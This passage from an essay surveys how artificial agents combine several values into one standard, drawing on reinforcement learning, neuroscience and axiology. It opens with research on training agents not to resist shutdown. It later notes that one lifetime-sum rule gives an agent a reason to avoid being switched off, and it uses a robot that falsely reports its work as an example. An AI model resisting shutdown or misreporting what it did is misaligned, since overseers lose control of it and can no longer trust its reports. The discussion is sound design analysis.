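An agent can also leave some options unranked and choose between them at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents to do this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They want future AI systems not to resist being switched off, so they propose that an agent should have preferences between courses of action that last equally long, but none between courses of different lengths. They say an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random instead of always taking the same one.

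The agents collected coins in nine small grid worlds. In one of these, a run ended after 4 steps unless the agent pressed a button, which extended it to 8. The agent was supposed to press the button in half of its runs and collect the most valuable coins it could reach in the time it had. An ordinary reward for coins would have taught it to always press the button, because it could reach a more valuable coin in a longer run.

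Thornley and colleagues instead grouped the runs into series and reduced the reward for whichever length the agent had been choosing too often. They scored each coin as a share of the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, then multiplied the score by

λ^(N − n/k),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many earlier runs in the series had this length, n is how many earlier runs there were in total, and k is the number of possible lengths. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short run in three of the first four runs. In the fifth, the multiplier is 0.9 for a short run and about 1.11 for a long one. The agent cannot tell how many runs have come before, so it cannot deliberately alternate, and its best policy is to choose each length half the time.

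Thornley and colleagues proved that this is the best policy under their reward, and their agents learned to collect coins effectively while varying the length of their runs. They did not need many more runs to learn this than ordinary training takes. The agents were very simple, so the result is only limited evidence about advanced ones. But it does show that the signal that trains an agent need not have the same form as the preferences the agent learns. The training signal was a single number, yet the agents learned incomplete preferences, which no utility function represents.

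### One learner for each need

Most experiments on separate assessments test whether they help an agent learn. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues put simulated agents in a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each agent had four internal levels, such as water and blood sugar, which fell slightly at each step and rose when the agent stood on the matching resource. All four levels started at 0.5, and the agent had to raise them to 5 and hold them there during a single life of 30,000 steps.

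One design used a single neural network to estimate the future reward of each move. The other used four smaller networks, each rewarded only for managing one level. The two designs had the same number of adjustable connections, about 1.09 million. To choose a move, the second design added the four networks' estimates for each direction and took the direction with the highest total.

The single learner needed a long initial period of random movement to do well, and it improved as the researchers lengthened that period. The four learners did as well as the best single learner, or better, with almost no random movement. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because the learners compete for control of the agent. When the thirst network directs the agent to water, the hunger network gets experience of squares to which it would not have sent the agent.

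Halfway through some lives, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The agent with four learners kept the other levels steady, but the single learner's control over them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

But part of this difference may be due to the formula for the single reward. The agent's total need, D, was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of its levels' distances from their targets, and its reward was any reduction in D. If all four levels are 1 away from their targets, correcting one lowers D from 2 to about 1.73, a reward of 0.27. If one level is instead stuck at 20, which is 15 away from its target, it adds 15⁴, or 50,625, to the sum. Correcting one of the others then lowers D by only about 0.002, so the agent gets almost no reward for it. The four separate rewards used squares. If the single reward had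 added up squares too, correcting a level that was 1 away would always have given a reward of 1. The test therefore changed both how needs were combined and whether one network or four learned about them, and its results cannot fully separate the two effects.

On the other hand, the researchers tuned the discount factor to suit the single learner and then gave the four learners the same setting, so this choice did not put the single learner at a disadvantage. A later study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested agents of this kind in various environments. Agents with a separate learner for each need again explored without being told to, coped better with a changing environment, and maintained their levels well as the number of needs increased. The researchers attribute the last two results to the agents' exploration and to more efficient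 representations, since each learner can concentrate on what matters for its own need.

Neither study shows that an agent can choose an action without combining its assessments into a single number. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the sub-agents in the 2023 study as competing when the agent selects an action. In the 2022 version, the agent learned from a vector, but that competition was an equally weighted sum, so the agent still used a single number to decide.

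Adding up separate estimates also has a weakness, because each learner's estimate assumes that learner will choose all later actions. Suppose one corridor leads to a fork, with food worth 10 on the left and water worth 10 on the right, and the agent has time for only one of them. The food learner's estimate assumes the agent will go left, and the water learner's assumes it will go right, so each values the corridor at 10 and the sum is 20. Another corridor leads to a room with food and water worth 6 each, for a sum of 12. The agent will take the first corridor and get 10 instead of 12. This matters less if the agent gives little weight to the distant future, as Dulberg and colleagues' agents did.

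*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* uses a similar design to model people exploring an unfamiliar environment in which three goal states paid money. The model has one learner for money and another for an internal reward such as novelty, and it chooses actions using a weighted sum of their estimates. It described the participants most accurately when the internal reward was novelty. This result only compares internal rewards, so it does not show that people learn about money and novelty separately.

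### Keeping the specialists

A search for good programs can also use separate assessments without weighting them. Lee Spector introduced lexicase selection in 2012 to choose which programs in an evolving population should have offspring. For each selection, the method puts the test cases in a new random order and keeps only the programs that did best on the first case. Among those, it keeps the ones that did best on the second, and so on until one program remains.

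Suppose there are five tests. Program U passes tests 1 to 4, V passes only test 5, and W passes only test 4. A method that selects the highest average would always choose U. Lexicase selection chooses V when test 5 comes first, which happens 20 per cent of the time, and U otherwise. It never chooses W, because U also passes test 4 and passes three tests that W fails. V is a poor program overall, but it has the population's only solution to test 5, and its descendants might combine that with solutions to the other tests.

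*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to prompts, the written instructions given to a language model for a task. Its system picks a prompt from a pool, tries it on a few examples and gives a language model a record of what happened. The model identifies what went wrong and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same examples, the system tests it on a larger set of tasks and adds it to the pool.

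To pick the next prompt to revise, GEPA finds the best score on each task and lists the prompts that achieved it. It excludes any that another prompt dominates, then picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it is best or tied for best. In the example with five tests, it would choose U 80 per cent of the time and V 20 per cent, as lexicase selection does. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which builds on GEPA, notes that excluding a prompt at this stage does not remove it from the pool.

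Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two others, changing only how the system picked prompts to revise. One always picked the prompt with the highest average score. The other, beam search, kept the four best prompts. The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B, a fairly small language model.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | Highest average | Best four | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 58.33 | 57.33 | 62.33 |
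| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 30.44 | 36.39 | 38.61 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.33 | 45.33 | 41.00 | 52.33 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.82 | 85.45 | 81.08 | 91.85 |
| Average | 48.84 | 54.89 | 53.95 | 61.28 |

GEPA gained 12.44 points on average, about twice as much as either of the other rules. On IFBench, the rule that always revised the prompt with the highest average ended up with a worse prompt than it started with. Agrawal and colleagues explain that such a search can get stuck. In one run, it found a better prompt on its first attempt, then used the rest of its budget on revisions that didn't improve it.

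This is fairly good evidence that separate assessments can help a search, because the other parts of the system stayed the same. But it comes from only one model and four benchmarks. When the search ends, GEPA still uses a single number, the average score, to choose which prompt to return.

Both methods favour specialists over compromises. Neither would ever select Q from the three taxi routes, because Q is not the best on speed or comfort, even though no other route dominates it. Agrawal and colleagues call their rule "Pareto-based", which is slightly misleading because the rule can exclude undominated options like Q. If a prompt was second best on every task but had the highest average, GEPA would return it at the end but never use it as a starting point for revision.

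Combining specialists does not always improve results. An optional step in GEPA merges prompts from different lines of descent, taking the better version of each part. With the language model GPT-4.1 Mini, merging raised the average gain across six benchmarks from 12.19 to 13.33 points. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, it lowered the gain from 9.62 to 7.17. Agrawal and colleagues think the merging happened too early for Qwen3 8B, before the lines of descent had diverged enough.

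They also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the language model itself. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 54.85 across the six benchmarks and GRPO averaged 48.91, although GRPO used 24,000 trial runs for each benchmark and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO did better on competition mathematics problems, by 38 to 32. These results don't show whether vectors work better than scalars, because the two methods change different things and receive different feedback. GRPO receives only a score, while GEPA also receives written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. A message that identifies the faulty line of code helps with credit assignment in a way that neither a single zero nor a list of zeros can. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which compares several methods for improving agents, warns that similar final gains can come from different processes.

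### Several rewards for one language model

Training a language model by reinforcement learning often uses more than one reward, such as one for a correct answer and another for the right format. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. With two rewards, the designer can add them before making this comparison, or make the comparison for each reward separately and add the results.

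Suppose the model writes four answers. One is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one is wrong and badly formatted.

| Answer | Correct | Format | Signal if added first | Signal if scaled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

If the designer adds the scores before scaling them, the correct answer gets the same encouragement as a wrong but well-formatted one. Scaling first gives the correct answer more, because it was the only correct answer in the group. It favours whichever quality is rarer in the group, even if that quality matters less. If two answers had been correct but badly formatted, one well formatted but wrong, and one neither correct nor well formatted, scaling first would have favoured the well-formatted wrong answer. So a designer who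 cares more about correctness still has to give it a larger weight.

Training with several rewards still ends up with one number per answer, because the model can only become more or less likely to give that answer. The rewards therefore have to be combined, by a sum or some other rule, before they can change its behaviour. Keeping them separate for longer preserves information that an early sum would lose.

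### What the brain suggests about a common scale

Animals face the same problem whenever they choose between food and water. Many neuroscientists think the brain solves it with a "common currency", a signal that represents the value of different goods on one scale. In a 2012 review of brain-imaging studies, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, represents the values of goods such as food and money on such a scale.

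Dopamine neurons provide similar evidence. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Armin Lak and colleagues in which a monkey chose between pictures that stood for different amounts of juice or banana. Its choices revealed how much it valued each reward. The researchers then showed it one picture at a time, delivered the reward 1.5 seconds later and recorded from individual dopamine neurons. The neurons' responses to the pictures reflected how much the monkey valued the reward, whether it was juice or banana.

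Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that such findings do not show that the brain calculates economic values at all. Neural activity can correlate with value for other reasons, and an animal could learn directly which action to take without first placing its options on a common scale. Dulberg and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to study agents with separate drives. Rohde and Di Paolo's light-seeking robot illustrates how a correlation can mislead, since one of its neurons tracked success but was part of the steering. However, Hayden and Niv's alternative does not require a vector either, because an animal could learn its actions directly from a single reward, as policy-gradient methods do.

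A rat's response to salt is hard to explain with a single learned value. In an experiment that Millidge and colleagues discuss, rats learned to associate one lever with sweet juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then put the rats in a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. If they had stored only one number for each lever, they should have avoided the salt lever until they tasted the salt again and found they now liked it.

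Millidge and colleagues propose that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and combines them according to the body's present needs:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

Here V₁(x) might be the amount of food the animal can expect from situation x, and m₁ how hungry it is. While the needs stay constant, this gives the same total as ordinary learning from one combined reward. When the needs change, the animal can recalculate the total at once. To do this, it must store somewhat more. In a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, it needs 108 values instead of 36. An alternative method that stores how often each square leads to each other square needs 1,296.

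The formula is limited because the stored values reflect how the animal behaved while it was learning them. Suppose a corridor leads to food on the left and water on the right, and the animal was always hungry and always turned left. It will have learned that the corridor leads to food but not water, so it may ignore the corridor when it becomes thirsty. The salt experiment avoids this difficulty because the rats had already learned what each lever went with. But Millidge and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for its result, which is that the rats might have remembered that the lever led to salt and worked out its value when they needed it. So the result shows that the rats stored more than a single number for each lever, but not that they stored several values.

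The model predicts that some dopamine neurons respond more to food and others more to drink. When Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from Lak's experiment, they found both these differences and responses to overall value. They describe the test as preliminary because it rests on 19 neurons from one monkey. If the finding holds up, it would support both sides to some extent, since the same population of neurons would carry information about both overall value and the kind of reward.

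Other recordings also suggest that dopamine signals carry information about more than the amount of reward. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that rats' dopamine neurons fired more when the rats received extra drops of a reward, and also when only the flavour changed. This fits with Costa and colleagues' finding that dopamine responds to errors in predicting neutral cues. A signal for an unexpected flavour could help a rat learn what to expect without indicating whether the new flavour is better.

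Another line of research began with mice performing a complicated decision task. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Ben Engelhard had recorded dopamine activity that he found hard to explain, and Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, first advised him to fit it to the standard model. In that model, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it received. In the later feature-specific model, different neurons calculate this difference from different features of the situation, such as what the animal sees.

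For example, suppose a light and a tone both precede a reward of 1, and the animal has learned to expect 0.3 from the light and 0.4 from the tone. The standard model predicts a single error of 1 − (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.3. In the feature-specific model, each of two groups of neurons receives half the reward signal. The light group signals an error of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the tone group signals 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which add up to the same total of 0.3.

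The components of this vector correspond to different clues about one reward, whereas those of the vector Jones had in mind correspond to different things worth having. A brain could therefore have thousands of feature-specific signals and still learn from a single scalar reward. Evidence for this model counts against the idea that every dopamine neuron broadcasts the same number, but not against the reward hypothesis.

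The evidence for the model is also incomplete. The dopamine responses to visual features reported in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* fit the model, but the paper adds that they might originate in the superior colliculus, a visual area, instead of the circuit the model suggests. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, accept that the original theory is probably too simple, since it has trouble explaining dopamine responses to sights and movements, among other things. They think a refined account of prediction errors can resolve some of the conflict.

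### Who sets the weights

In Millidge and colleagues' model, the animal's body sets the weights. Hunger raises the weight on food, and eating lowers it again. Evolution has presumably tuned these responses, since an animal that weighted its needs badly would be less likely to survive. An artificial agent has no such history, so someone has to set the weights or choose a process for setting them.

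Designers sometimes decide how much each assessment counts without noticing. Dulberg and colleagues gave their agents' four needs equal weights, but the equal weights were meaningful only because they had also given all four levels the same target, starting point and rate of decline. GEPA has no explicit weights, but a prompt's chance of selection depends on how many tasks it leads on, so whoever assembles the tasks sets the weights. If 30 of the tasks are about algebra and 3 are about geometry, a prompt that is best at algebra will be chosen ten times as often as one that is best at geometry.

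If the weights are explicit, other people can at least see and dispute them, and an owner can change them without retraining the agent, as with the robot that had counted both cans and bottles. If the agent can change the weights itself, the designer must decide whether the agent should judge a change by its current weights or the new ones.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that another learning agent could set the weights, adjusting each drive's influence as circumstances change. This might well work better than a fixed sum. But the second agent would need its own reward, and whoever wrote that reward would have to decide how much thirst is acceptable for a given amount of food.

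## What axiology contributes to the design of agents

Deciding how much thirst an agent may accept for a given amount of food means judging how two goods compare. Axiologists study such judgements in general, and each of their main questions corresponds to a choice a designer must make about the performance standard. Their answers help much more with some of these choices than with others.

### What to reward and what to leave to learning

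Philosophers ask which things have final value and which are only means. A designer faces a similar question when deciding what to reward directly and what the agent should learn to value because it leads to reward. Rewarding a means as well as its end can count the same good twice. Suppose the can-collecting robot earns 1 for each can, and its designer adds 0.5 for every recharge because a charged battery is useful. The robot then earns more from three recharges than from one can, so it may do best by repeatedly draining its battery and recharging.

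But a reward for a means can also speed up learning, as the penalty for thirst did in Singh and colleagues' simulations. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add one without distorting the goal. The designer gives each state s a number, Φ(s), for how promising it looks. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1, and Φ is 0.5 for a full battery and 0 for a flat one. The robot gains 0.5 when it charges and loses 0.5 as the battery runs down, so going back and forth earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form do not change which policies are best.

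Human values may not divide neatly into ends and means. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) suggests that they are concepts covering situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that people come to value those situations for their own sake. For example, a child may first like visiting a neighbour for the biscuits and later value the friendship itself. On this account, a person's ends began as something like a learned value function. A machine learning human values would be wrong to treat the friendship as a way of getting biscuits and look for a cheaper way to get them.

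The distinction between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it as a means matters most when circumstances change. Sotala recalls that American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, up to an indefinite height. Under that rule, every long aeroplane flight would have trespassed on countless properties. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The landowners lost something valuable if control of the sky was worth having for its own sake, but very little if it mattered only because it let them use their land in peace. An agent that had learned the old rule without learning its purpose could not tell how much they had lost.

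### What the standard takes as input

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing has value, such as states of the world, acts, or whole lives and histories. For a designer, the question becomes what information the standard should receive.

In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, Noriega and Plaza assess values by the state of the world, which they assume is observable and shows how far a value is satisfied. In their example, a city that wants sustainable water use turns "sustainability" into a target for average consumption per person. It can then promote water-saving devices and check whether consumption falls. This measurable target is only a proxy for sustainability, since residents could also meet it by buying bottled water from a drier region.

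People care about some things that do not affect the outcome. Suppose a delivery robot leaves a parcel on the step and falsely reports that it rang the bell. Nobody was at home, so the parcel would be in the same place either way. A standard based only on the parcel's final position scores this robot and an honest one equally. The designer can score the report, or can add a log of the robot's behaviour to the state and score that. Both remedies penalise the lie, so the designer has to decide what to record but does not have to settle whether acts or states are the true bearers of value.

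Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, distinguishes judging value impartially from judging it from the agent's own position. This distinction does change the robot's behaviour, however complete the record is. Suppose the robot can prevent two other robots from lying by telling one lie itself. If the standard subtracts a point for every lie in the fleet, the robot should lie, because lying loses one point and honesty loses two. If it subtracts a point only for the robot's own lies, the robot loses nothing by being honest. Roff notes that the impartial view has trouble explaining special duties, such as those of parents to their children, but gives some protection against preferences that would harm other people. The designer of a household robot has to take a position on this when deciding how much weight to give the neighbours' interests.

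### Whether the parts add up

Suppose two programs each work for three days. One produces daily results worth 1, 2 and 3, and the other produces 3, 2 and 1. A plain sum gives both programs 6, although many people would say the improving one did better. Ordinary discounting favors the declining one. If each day's delay multiplies a result by 0.9, the improving program scores 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23 and the declining one scores 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61.

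Before changing the formula, a designer should ask why improvement seems better. It may seem better only because it suggests higher output later. If the improving program produces 4 on the fourth day and the other produces 0, their totals are 10 and 6, so the plain sum already favours the improving one. In that case improvement is a means to a higher total, and the designer can keep the sum but needs to calculate it over a longer period.

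Others think the order matters in itself. The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that a life which rises from hardship to success can be better than one that falls from success to hardship, even if both contain the same total of good moments. A designer who agrees could add a bonus of b for each point by which a result exceeds the previous day's, and subtract the same for each point by which it falls short. These changes add up to the difference between the last day and the first, so the total is

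r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + b(r₃ − r₁).

If b is 0.5, the improving program scores 7 and the declining one 5. If b is 1.5, the improving program scores 9, but it could have scored 9.5 by producing nothing on the first day. The first day's result has a weight of 1 − b in the total score, which is negative when b is above 1, so the formula then rewards the program for deliberately starting badly.

Even with the bonus, the total is a sum with a different weight for each day. John Broome examines when such sums are legitimate in *Weighing Goods* (1991). The key condition is separability, which means that the ranking of what happens on some days never depends on what happens on the others. If at least three days matter, every group of days is separable, and the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, then each day can be given a score so that the total scores rank the histories correctly, though these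 scores need not be the raw results.

Someone who cares that results never fall violates Broome's condition. Suppose she adds 2 points to the plain sum if they never do. She prefers 2, 2, 2 (worth 8) to 3, 2, 2 (worth 7), but she also prefers 3, 3, 3 (worth 11) to 2, 3, 3 (worth 10). No daily scores can reproduce both preferences, because a 2 on the first day would have to score both more and less than a 3. A program that serves her has to remember whether its results have ever fallen. Before adding up daily scores, a designer can therefore use the condition to check whether the person's view of Monday's result depends on what happens on Tuesday.

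A single situation may also be worth more or less than the sum of the values of its parts. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that some wholes are like this, and he called them organic unities. He thought that awareness of a beautiful object has great value, although the object has little value if nobody perceives it, and awareness has little by itself. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock gives the example of a bowl of vanilla ice cream, which is good, but much less so if you have to eat a dill pickle first.

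Philosophers disagree about how to describe these cases. Moore held that a part keeps the same intrinsic value in every whole, while others, such as Jonathan Dancy, think that its value can change. Suppose the ice cream alone is worth 5 and the pickle alone is worth 1, but eating both is worth −2. On Moore's description, the combination contributes a further −8. On Dancy's, the ice cream might be worth −3 when eaten with the pickle. A program that stores −2 for the pair will make the same choices whichever description is right.

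### When no option is best

Suppose a booking program has to choose between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains for an owner who thinks neither is better. If the program scores both at 70, a £5 discount on the seaside week will make it choose that one. The owner may reply that £5 makes no difference to her choice, although she would rather pay less for the same week by the sea. If she is right, the two holidays were not equally good, because a small improvement to one of two equally good things makes it better than the other.

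Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that they can instead be "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A bad painter, Talentlessi, is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. A series of slightly better painters could lead from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable. If she is right, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

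Her argument depends on the principle that small differences cannot have this effect, and a critic could reject that principle. Broome offered another explanation in 1997, that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, so there is no definite answer to which of the two is better. Or one holiday may definitely be better, and nobody has worked out which.

| Why neither holiday comes first | Would £5 off settle it? | What the program could do |
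|---|---|---|
| They are equally good | Yes | Toss a coin, or take any discount |
| One is better, but nobody knows which | Only until someone finds out more | Look for more information |
| It is vague which is better | No | Stop searching and take either |
| They are on a par | No | Ask the owner to commit to one |
| They are incomparable | No | Offer both and leave the choice to her |

Several of these explanations would often lead to the same program, since a list of both holidays suits an owner who finds them incomparable, on a par or vaguely ranked. But if the mountain week is superb and the seaside one dreary, Chang's view allows the program to rank them, whereas a program that treated different kinds of holiday as incomparable would trouble the owner needlessly. Parity can also affect later choices. In *Hard Choices* (2017) Chang argues that a person who faces options on a par can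 commit herself to one of them and thereby gain a new reason for it. If the owner decides that she is a mountain person, the program should use that decision next year instead of tossing another coin. The commitment has to be her own, because a program that invented one would be making the choice for her.

### Hartman's attempt at a formal science of value

Robert Hartman, a twentieth-century philosopher, tried to give axiology a formal structure that would apply to anything. His central definition is that a thing is good if it fulfils its concept. Edwards, in *Axiological Values in Natural Scientists and the Natural Sciences*, explains that this means having all the properties the thing is supposed to have. Things that have only some of them may be fair, average or poor, and one thing is better than another if it has more of the relevant properties. Edwards, an adherent of the theory, adds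 that most judgements of this kind have nothing to do with morality. A scientist who calls an experiment good, for example, is measuring it against a set of expectations.

Defining a good thing as one that fulfils its concept closely resembles setting a performance standard. A designer might decide that a good delivery is punctual, undamaged and in the right place. But if the designer only counts properties, a late, intact parcel scores the same as a punctual, broken one. The count also depends on how the designer divides the properties. If "punctual" becomes "left the depot on time" and "arrived on time", the broken parcel can score higher. The definition also gives no way to tell which concepts are worth fulfilling, since an excellent thumbscrew fulfils its concept even though it is a torture device.

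Hartman distinguished three dimensions of value. Systemic value belongs to ideas, rules and other products of thought, extrinsic value to things and activities in the practical world, and intrinsic value to unique individuals, above all people. He ranked people above things and things above ideas. A care robot built on this ranking would interrupt its timetable to catch a falling vase, but if a patient were falling at the same time, it would catch the patient instead.

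Robert Hartman ranked intrinsic value above extrinsic value, and extrinsic above systemic. He supported this ranking in *The Structure of Value* (1967) with the mathematics of infinite sets. He argued that systemic concepts have a finite number of properties, while extrinsic ones can have as many as there are whole numbers, and intrinsic ones even more. But within each infinite dimension, counting properties can fail to show that one thing is worse than another. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, so a car that lacked every second one of its infinitely many good properties would still have as many as a perfect car.

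The ranking between dimensions may be too strict. If a person outranks any quantity of things, the slightest risk of bruising someone outweighs any amount of property, and the robot ends up like the taxi that never leaves its garage. Edwards allows exceptions, because it can be appropriate to value something as if it belonged to another dimension. For example, scientists can love their work much as they love their families. Allowing exceptions is sensible, but something other than the ranking has to determine when to make them, and the designer of the care robot still has to write that part.

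### How a limited agent could compute values

Pollock, a philosopher who also worked on artificial reasoning, takes up a more practical question in *Evaluative Cognition*. He asks how an agent with limited memory could work out the value of anything.

Economists often start with a person's preferences and derive numbers from them. Pollock argues that no real agent could store the ranking this requires. He estimates that at least 150 simple features of the world matter to a person, and probably many more. Since combinations of features can matter too, a full ranking would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Some of these combinations are impossible, such as a light that is both on and off, but the list would still be far too long without them.

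If the agent instead stores a number for each simple feature and adds the numbers, it needs only about 300 entries. It cannot shorten a ranking this way, because positions in a ranking cannot be meaningfully added. If we know only that someone prefers ice cream to coffee and coffee to tea, we cannot tell whether she would give up the ice cream to get both coffee and tea.

In Pollock's scheme, the agent adds values by default. When a combination is worth more or less than the sum of its parts, the agent stores the combination's value as an exception that overrides the sum. With the earlier numbers, ice cream after a pickle is worth −2. If sunshine is worth 2, eating both in the sun is worth 0. When two exceptions share a part, the agent adds their values and subtracts the shared part's value once to avoid counting it twice. If ice cream with coffee is worth 8, then the pickle, the ice cream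 and the coffee together are worth −2 + 8 − 5 = 1, unless the agent has stored a separate value for all three together.

Representing Moore's organic unities therefore takes extra memory. Exceptions for every pair of 300 simple features would require 44,850 entries, and exceptions for every group of three would add about 4.5 million. The scheme works only if most goods combine independently. Pollock defends this assumption by comparing it to ordinary causal reasoning, in which people expect a cause to have its usual effect in new surroundings unless they know of something that interferes.

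A neural network is an alternative to a ranking or an additive list. It can represent many interactions between features without storing each as a separate exception. Sotala describes a DeepMind game-playing program that learned similar representations for *Space Invaders* screens that looked different but had similar values. Pollock's list, however, has the advantage that a person can read and correct its entries.

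An engineer can write the entries for an agent that works in a narrow setting. But an agent cannot value democracy unless it has the concept of democracy, and it can hardly acquire that concept without knowing a lot about the world. Pollock concludes that a sophisticated agent must learn most of its entries. In people, he traces them to a general feeling of liking or disliking one's present situation. In his example, a woman is convinced that she likes foreign travel, although every trip makes her miserable. Once she notices this, she should lower the value she gives to travel.

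The feeling can be misleading, because false beliefs can produce it. Pollock uses Robert Nozick's example of an experience machine, which can make people believe whatever they would most like to be true. It could convince Pollock that he had found a unified theory of physics, and he would be content. But he wants to find the theory, not just to believe he has found it. He therefore proposes that an agent should estimate how much it would like its situation if it knew the relevant facts. This answers Russell and Norvig's worry that an agent could meet its own standard of success by deceiving itself, at least if the agent's estimate is honest.

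Pollock adds up how much an agent likes its situation over the rest of its life, without discounting, so daily amounts of 1, 2 and 3 tie with 3, 2 and 1. But he also observes that people's expectations, and to a lesser extent their memories, affect how much they like the present. Someone who knows that things are getting better may enjoy the middle day more than someone who knows they are getting worse, changing that day's amount and breaking the tie. A drawback of the rule for machines is that an agent that usually likes its situation can increase its total by running for longer, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

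### Learning how people rank their values

An owner who cannot write down her values might still be able to compare examples. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use this idea to separate two things that a single reward combines: how far an option serves each value, and how much each value matters to a particular person.

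In their terms, an alignment function gives every option a number for how well it serves one value. The grounding function is the list of these functions, one for each value. A person's value system is a ranking of the options, with ties allowed, that is based on the grounding function. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the alignment functions, a value system function combines them into one number,

f(A₁, A₂, …),

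that ranks the options in the same order. This "value system" is a performance standard for comparing options, and a person can have one without any machine containing it.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a choice between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so she takes the highway, although it is slower and she cares more about efficiency. They warn that any such sum depends on the units of the scores. If the efficiency scores were twice as large, the totals would be −9.2 and −9.6, and she would take the city route with the same weights.

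The method learns the grounding first. An expert compares two routes or courses of action on one value and says how much better one is, as a number y between 0 and 1:

y = e^A / (e^A + e^A′).

Here A and A′ are the two alignments. The city route does better on efficiency, which gives a y of about 0.57, and worse on sustainability, which gives a y of about 0.31. A neural network learns to reproduce these comparisons. A second procedure, inverse reinforcement learning, then searches for weights that would explain a particular agent's observed behavior.

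Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters had to balance professionalism (following good practice) against "proximity" (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). In the other, drivers who cared to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency crossed part of Shanghai's road network. Given the learned groundings and the agents' true weights, the program predicted which of two random courses of action an agent would prefer. Its predictions were correct in more than 98 per cent of cases for the firefighters and in all cases for the drivers.

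The program also recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. It sometimes failed to recover the drivers' weights, although it reproduced their routes perfectly. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 respectively. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights can explain the same routes. Even so, the learned value system predicted 95 per cent of this driver's preferences between random routes.

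The remaining error could matter if conditions changed. Suppose a new road saves one unit of time but requires four more units of fuel. The driver would gain 0.67 by her own weights, so she would take the road. By the inferred weights, the time saved adds 0.45 and the extra fuel subtracts 0.59, so a car acting on her behalf would not take it. A designer who wants to know what someone values, and not just what she will do next, therefore needs to observe her in situations where her values conflict.

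The method also builds in answers to several axiological questions. It assumes that the alignment of a course of action is the sum of the alignments of its steps, so steps scoring 1, 2 and 3 tie with steps scoring 3, 2 and 1. It combines values by a weighted sum, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive. For example, a driver may put efficiency first in general but sustainability first in crowded neighbourhoods. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means. Two colleagues may both want fairness, but if one understands it as equal workloads and the other as balanced give and take, different weights would not capture their disagreement.

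All the data came from simulated agents that followed their values. People's choices are less reliable evidence of what they value. Sotala cites an experiment in which children chose between pointing at a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and received the treats on the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray with five, even though they understood the rule. A program that inferred their values from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

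### Reasons to doubt that axiology helps

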